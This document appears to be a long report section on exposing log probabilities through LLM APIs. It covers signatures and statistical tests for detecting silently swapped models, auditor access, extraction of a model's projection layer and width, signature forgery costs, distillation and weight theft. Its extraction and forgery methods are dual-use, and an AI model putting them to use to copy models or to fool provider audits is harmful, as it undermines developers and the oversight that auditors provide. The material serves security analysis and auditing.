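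Customers who need log probabilities can use a model that still returns them, which may be an older model or a newer one with reasoning switched off. Either may give worse answers, so the customer may have to choose between a better answer and a measure of confidence.

Sudden changes make restrictions more disruptive for developers. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one developer who had used the feature in important projects for almost a year described access as "very, very inconsistent". The feature had worked through one Google API, then the other, then both, and then stopped again. Several others found that code working the day before now returned only an error.

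## Using exposed scores to check a provider

Outsiders can also use log probabilities to check what a provider is serving. A customer who pays for a particular model can't see which one answers. The provider could swap in a smaller model, round the weights to save money, add a hidden prompt or make a mistake. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gives two examples from 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts three times because of rogue employees or bad updates, and bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

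Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might choose to keep the leak they found in 2024 as a feature, because customers have more reason to trust a provider if they can detect changes to its model. They considered the harm small because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and because prompt inversion and model copying were already known threats that the leak only makes cheaper to carry out.

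### The model image as a signature

The method relies on the model image, which in the four-token example is the set of scores in which the third equals the sum of the first two and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. Suppose fine-tuning changes the third row of W from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1). The hidden state (1, 2) now gives the scores (1, 2, 3.2, 0), which are outside the original image because the third score is no longer the sum of the first two. A new hidden prompt would change only the hidden state, perhaps to (3, 1), and the resulting scores of (3, 1, 4, 5) would still be in the image.

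Someone who regularly collects full sets of scores can use this difference to guess what the provider did.

| Scores for a fixed prompt | Model image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed by a low-rank correction | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

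LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it trains, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues left how to recognize a LoRA update to later work. A developer can also apply LoRA to the attention blocks alone, which leaves W unchanged, so the update would look like a new hidden prompt.

The image can also identify the source of an output. The researchers took one set of scores from a checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and tried to rebuild it as a weighted sum of outputs from each of several Pythia models. This worked only with outputs from the same checkpoint. An auditor could use the test to catch a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model. However, a failed match doesn't clear the company, because even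 slight fine-tuning changes the image.

### A signature that is harder to forge

Anyone who has extracted a model's image can invent scores that fit it. In the toy model, (1, 1, 2, 1) obeys both rules even if no prompt ever produced it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether scores lie on the model's "ellipse", the paper's term for the ellipsoid that W makes from the sphere of normalized hidden states.

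Suppose normalization gives every hidden state in the toy model a length of 1. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) has this length and gives the scores (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4). Someone who knows W can convert any set of scores back into a hidden state and measure its length. The invented scores convert back to (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41, so they fail this check. A forger who knows only the image can't measure the length, because the image doesn't determine the hidden state's coordinates.

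The researchers tested the method on outputs from four open models. They first adjusted each output to fit the other models' images, as a forger would. The outputs still matched their true source's ellipse better than any other model's, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

All known methods of forging the signature start with finding the ellipse, which takes about d(d + 3)/2 full outputs for a model of width d. That is 5 outputs for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a model of width 4,096. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the query costs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

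| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

By comparison, extracting enough of babbage-002's projection layer to forge its image would cost only $12, by Carlini and colleagues' estimate. The attacker would then have to fit the ellipse. The researchers estimate that fitting it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from ellipses with at most 256 dimensions. They call the estimate a rough guide and can't rule out a forgery method that avoids fitting the ellipse.

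Checking an output takes only one full set of log probabilities and a short calculation, but the checker must know the secret final layer. The researchers suggest that a law could require providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log probabilities. This would work only if the user had received them, and most customers don't. Each check also covers only one token, so someone could collect genuine outputs and arrange them into an answer the model never gave. One proposed remedy is to use prompt inversion to test whether the later log probabilities fit the earlier text.

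The order of the tokens can also serve as a signature, without any probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding another projection layer that allows the same rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It is still unknown whether someone could forge a single ranking. Exposing full rankings also creates a security risk, because an attacker with enough of them can recover an approximate copy of the projection layer. The block-list that Carlini and colleagues suggested as a replacement for logit bias would expose these rankings, since a customer could ban the top token, see which one replaces it, and repeat.

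For Pythia-70M, a list of roughly 370 to 16,000 top tokens would identify the model without revealing the layer, but OpenAI's API returns at most 20. The signature is also fragile. A single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made every full ranking in the test impossible, as did storing the weights at lower precision. Rankings are therefore useful for checking whether supposedly leaked weights are genuine, but an honest provider that rounds its weights would fail this check.

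### Testing which model an API serves

Statistical tests need much less access. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source agree more often than answers from different sources, the models may differ. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the gap each time.

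With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as rounding and watermarking. In summer 2024, the researchers used it on 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. But a difference doesn't prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also choose their own temperatures, default prompts and software, usually without documenting these choices, and that their effects can look like a substitution.

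A dishonest provider can also make text-only tests much less effective. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of four open models from that of versions rounded to 8 bits. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test could detect rounding in larger models, but not when the provider used the rounded version for only a fifth of requests.

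Cai and colleagues found log probabilities to be the strongest signal of which model a provider is running that is available without special hardware. But an auditor needs the real model's weights for comparison, and log probabilities vary somewhat between chips and software versions. A provider can also withhold them, or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

### Tracking changes over time

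An auditor who compares an API with its own past doesn't need the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record its top log probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and average each token's values. The score is the average absolute difference:

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

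Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. If "mat" moved from −0.41 to −0.47 and "sofa" from −1.41 to −1.31, S would be 0.08. Shuffling the measurements between periods shows whether ordinary variation could explain the difference.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are calculated for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

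| Test | Access needed | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Top log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two tests overlap, so the clearest overall advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. They also revealed smaller changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, tracking log probabilities reliably detected the loss of about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions were reliable only when at least one in 16 was deleted, and Gao and colleagues' test only when at least half were.

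B3IT, a text-only method that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues introduced in 2026, has removed much of this advantage. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. With the temperature at zero, tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic can then change which of the two the API returns. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the API starts returning the same token every time. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, which almost anyone can afford, while the next-best text-only test cost $67 for 0.88. The set of altered models was larger than in the 2025 study, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

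The researchers found suitable B3IT prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it needs to see the first word the model writes. It also works best at very low temperatures. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't set the temperature or see log probabilities, so they may not be able to use either B3IT or the method that relies on log probabilities.

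Both methods found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. B3IT found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

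Of the 37 changes found with log probabilities, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Log probabilities from an unmodified open model reveal nothing new about its weights. The best evidence that customers need to monitor providers therefore comes mostly from services where exposing scores carries little risk of extraction.

### How much access auditors need

Audits have the broader purpose of finding out whether a model is dangerous or unfair. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can't do this well if they see only inputs and outputs. A limited number of queries can reveal some failures but can't rule out others. An auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

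An auditor might want to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. An auditor who can read the model's internal state can check whether it encodes the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to them. Access to the weights also lets auditors search for harmful inputs more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

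*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying the system gives direct evidence of how it behaves in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This argument does not establish when auditors need more than black-box access.

Casper and colleagues' argument only weakly supports making log probabilities public. They class log probabilities as "grey-box" access, between seeing only a model's text and having full access to its weights, and most of the techniques they recommend require much more access than that. Log probabilities do make some tests more precise. For example, a tester can use them to calculate how often a model would give a rare but dangerous one-word answer.

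### Restricting access to vetted auditors

A provider can give auditors this access without offering it to the public. Casper and colleagues suggest a special API that lets auditors run their own analyses without copying the weights, or secure rooms at the developer's offices, similar to the on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access, with log probabilities in the middle one. They hope these levels will clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

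In practice, companies decide how much access to give outside auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), this is often only black-box access, although government institutes in the United States and Britain have had more for some pre-release tests. Auditors also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

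Vetting also doesn't remove the risk of leaks. An evaluator with log probabilities could work out a model's hidden dimension, and one who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire from their competitors.

Private access is least useful for detecting silent changes. An auditor who examines a model before release can't tell whether the public API still serves it six months later. A provider could also send the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. An auditor could avoid this by opening an ordinary account, but would then see only what other customers see. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method meant to work within that limit. The auditor holds secret verification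 material and checks the model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users can see.

Special hardware could prove a model's identity without exposing any scores. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model in one with 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced text less than 3% more slowly than it did without the environment. The provider has to agree to use the hardware, and customers of a closed model would still need someone to confirm that the certified file is the advertised model. Without that confirmation, customers could still use the certificate to check whether the file had changed since their last request.

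## How much protection partial exposure removes

Anyone who argues that log probabilities and embeddings undermine closed deployment has to defend four premises:

1. Closed deployment protects something valuable.
2. The scores or vectors that an API returns contain part of it.
3. Outsiders couldn't get that part from the model's text alone.
4. Outsiders can do something useful or harmful with it.

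The argument fails if any of these is false. AI companies accept the first. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a company that appears to be OpenAI says it offers its best models through an API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". But closed deployment protects several things, including the weights, the enforcement of safeguards, and the secrecy of a model's design and data, and the argument is stronger for some of these than for others.

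### A small share of the weights

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the weights are worth stealing because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing, including a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights file also needs the model's architecture, which the file may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

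Log probabilities can reveal the projection layer, which has V × d parameters for a vocabulary of V tokens and a hidden dimension of d. The layer's share of the model's parameters depends mainly on the model's size.

| Model | Projection layer | Whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million | 124 million | 31% |
| ada | 50,257 × 1,024 ≈ 51 million | 350 million | 15% |
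| babbage | 50,257 × 2,048 ≈ 103 million | 1.3 billion | 8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 262 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |

Ada and babbage, the two production models whose full layers Carlini and colleagues recovered, were small even at the time. The figures for them assume that both used GPT-2's vocabulary and had the sizes EleutherAI estimated.

The share shrinks in larger models because the other layers grow faster. With the earlier approximation of 12·L·d² parameters for L layers, the ratio of the projection layer to the other layers is

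V·d / (12·L·d²) = V / (12·L·d)

The ratio of parameters in the projection layer to parameters in the transformer layers is 0.45 for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 transformer layers, and 0.004 for LLaMA 65B, which has 80. If gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096 and 7 billion parameters, as Finlayson and colleagues guessed, its projection layer was about 6% of the model. If it had four times as many parameters at the same width, the share was about 1.5%.

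An attacker learns slightly less than these figures suggest, because the attack recovers the matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates. That change has d² entries, so the scores determine only V·d − d² independent numbers. For LLaMA 65B, that is about 195 million, or 0.3% of the model's parameters.

Ordinary text doesn't seem to reveal this layer, since even the attacks that work without log probabilities need logit bias. The argument fails for the weights because nobody can do much with the layer alone. It converts a hidden state into scores, but the missing layers compute that hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, the layer holds 31% of the parameters but can't continue a sentence without the others.

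RAND is not sure that 1% of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, or that developers need to protect so small a part. It thinks 25% might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many models use a mixture of experts and a thief could presumably run one with some of its experts missing. The projection layer contains no experts, so even a quarter of a model's parameters would be of little use if they all came from that layer.

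### Safeguards and capable copies

A provider can watch for abuse of a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

A provider keeps control of its model even if someone learns the model's width or final layer. Someone who had extracted ada's projection layer still had to send every prompt to OpenAI to get an answer. A capable copy, however, can run outside the provider's control. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* lists military, surveillance and cyber operations as possible uses for copies without safety measures.

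The danger to safeguards therefore depends on how much scores help someone make a copy. Nie and colleagues' student models regained nearly all of the teacher's added skill from text alone, and those Anthropic accused of copying in 2026 seem to have collected only text. Scores might make a copy somewhat better or cheaper, but a provider that hid them would still face most of the danger.

A copy that is less capable than the original can still be dangerous if it can do a harmful task and doesn't refuse, even though the original would have refused.

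Hiding log probabilities also doesn't stop copiers from collecting a model's text output in violation of rules about who may use it. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, but it reports that labs reached the model through resellers, which spread the traffic across large networks of fraudulent accounts.

Scores can make automated searches for harmful prompts more efficient, though the provider still receives the requests and can act on them.

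### What a rival or regulator learns from the width

OpenAI has treated a model's width as worth hiding, at least while the model is in use. Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request, but published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had already deprecated them.

A rival could use the width of a current model to estimate its size and running cost. If gpt-3.5-turbo really had 7 billion parameters, a rival who knew this would also know that a fairly small model was good enough for a very popular product. But the rival couldn't confirm the parameter count from the width alone, because a mixture-of-experts model with the same width could be many times larger.

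The methods used to build a model are usually worth much more than its dimensions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods and cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards. By contrast, learning that a model has a width of 4,096 doesn't teach a rival how to train one, and the GPT-3 paper already listed a model of that width in 2020.

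Outsiders can also learn about a model's design without log probabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's benchmark results, outputs and response times may reveal part of its architecture. Tests that use only the model's text output can give a rough estimate of its size, though log probabilities are much better for finding its exact width.

People are probably a bigger risk than the API. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a company's methods, including model extraction, but the experts at their 2025 workshop consistently named human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and conversations designed to make employees reveal secrets, as the highest priority. Many employees need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and any of them could easily reveal its width.

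A regulator would gain little from the width alone. It could not verify a company's reported parameter count this way, because models of the same width can differ greatly in size. A regulator with legal powers could ask the company for its full specifications and use the width to check part of the answer.

### Training data and customers' text

Hiding log probabilities makes it more expensive to test whether a model was trained on a particular passage, but doesn't prevent it, because methods that use only the model's text output can work about as well.

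Stored embeddings are a clearer case of an output that reveals something valuable, since a thief who has only the vectors has no easier way to read the documents. Closed deployment doesn't protect those documents, because the attack can work without the encoder's weights if the attacker pays to query the encoder like any other customer. The customer depends instead on the security of the database that stores the vectors.

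### Extraction compared with weight theft

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights or copy what the model can do. Only model extraction and distillation rely on collecting the model's answers. The rest include stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of an entire model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral. Anyone who obtains a leaked model file can immediately use the whole model at its original quality, whereas Carlini and colleagues' attack recovers only one layer. A distilled copy is more useful than that layer, but making one requires collecting data and paying for training, and the copy is usually weaker than the original.

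Some of the experts thought attackers could very easily extract a model's weights from its answers, and others thought this was obviously infeasible. RAND reports that most of the experts agreed on how uncertain the question was, and it treats that uncertainty as a major concern in itself.

RAND's recommendations suggest that it did not see exposing logits as an urgent threat to the full weights. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND would let customers receive tokens or even logits if the security team has certified that the full weights would be hard to extract through the interface. RAND would also have the provider limit how fast each account can query the model and watch for requests that look like distillation.

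For SL4, a security level meant to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, RAND suggests changing outputs slightly, for example by adding a little noise to log probabilities. Khilar's experiments suggest that this would protect the projection layer better than it would protect the width. RAND considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most other measures it recommends.

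Anthropic refers to these levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July states that developers whose models reach certain dangerous capabilities should have to make a strong argument that neither the use of their products nor the theft of their weights will greatly raise the risk of someone causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic thinks models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or fully automate AI research, would probably require security at roughly SL4. It recommends this standard for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting it if its competitors don't.

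Distillation doesn't fit neatly into either of the policy's two routes to harm, because someone who distills a model uses the product as a customer would but ends up with separate weights that the provider doesn't control.

According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic also recommends defending against distillation with software that looks for suspicious patterns in API traffic, stricter checks on educational and research accounts, and changes that make a model's outputs less useful for training a copy. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of the company's risk assessments, mentions sections on distillation defences and weight security.

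### Whether small leaks could add up

The case for caution is that later attacks may extract much more than today's, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. They wanted to show that model stealing could work on the largest models in use, and didn't expect to steal an entire production model. Earlier attacks that aimed for an exact copy recovered either a whole small network or nothing useful.

Attackers can also combine leaks from different sources. Carlini and colleagues cite 2020 research showing that an attacker on the same server as a language model can find the sizes of all its hidden layers. Someone who also extracted the projection layer would know much more about the architecture than the API alone reveals.

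Research on extraction has already helped prompt recovery, because the method of Nazir and colleagues relies on the same low-dimensional structure that makes it possible to extract the projection layer.

RAND cites a precedent from mobile phones. GSM networks originally verified a phone's identity with an algorithm that used a secret key. Attackers could extract the key by running the algorithm repeatedly, even though its designers had tried to prevent this. Developers have not designed current AI models to resist such attacks.

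The comparison has limits. The phone's key was short, and anyone who had it could impersonate the phone. A language model has no short secret from which an attacker could calculate the remaining weights. An attacker would need to recover billions of numbers through many nonlinear layers, and the published attacks on production models have not gone beyond the last layer.

The argument against alarm over partial exposure is that text outputs leak more than scores do, and that weight theft is a greater loss. Nie and colleagues conclude that hiding scores "complements but cannot replace" other controls on an API. A provider that hides every score but lets copiers collect millions of written answers still exposes the more useful material. Likewise, adding noise to log probabilities does little if an employee can steal the weights.

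These comparisons help a provider decide what to fix first, but they don't show that scores are harmless. Removing an API setting takes much less work than defending a data centre against a foreign intelligence service, so a provider could easily do both. Removing scores would mainly hurt customers who use them in their products and outsiders who use them to check the provider.

With present methods, exposing scores seems to remove little protection from the weights or the safeguards, and somewhat more from the secrecy of a model's design. The case for caution would be much stronger if someone recovered the layer below the projection layer in a production model, because the same method might then work on the next layer down. It would also be stronger if log probabilities were found to make copying much easier when the student and teacher come from different model families, which Nie and colleagues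 left open.
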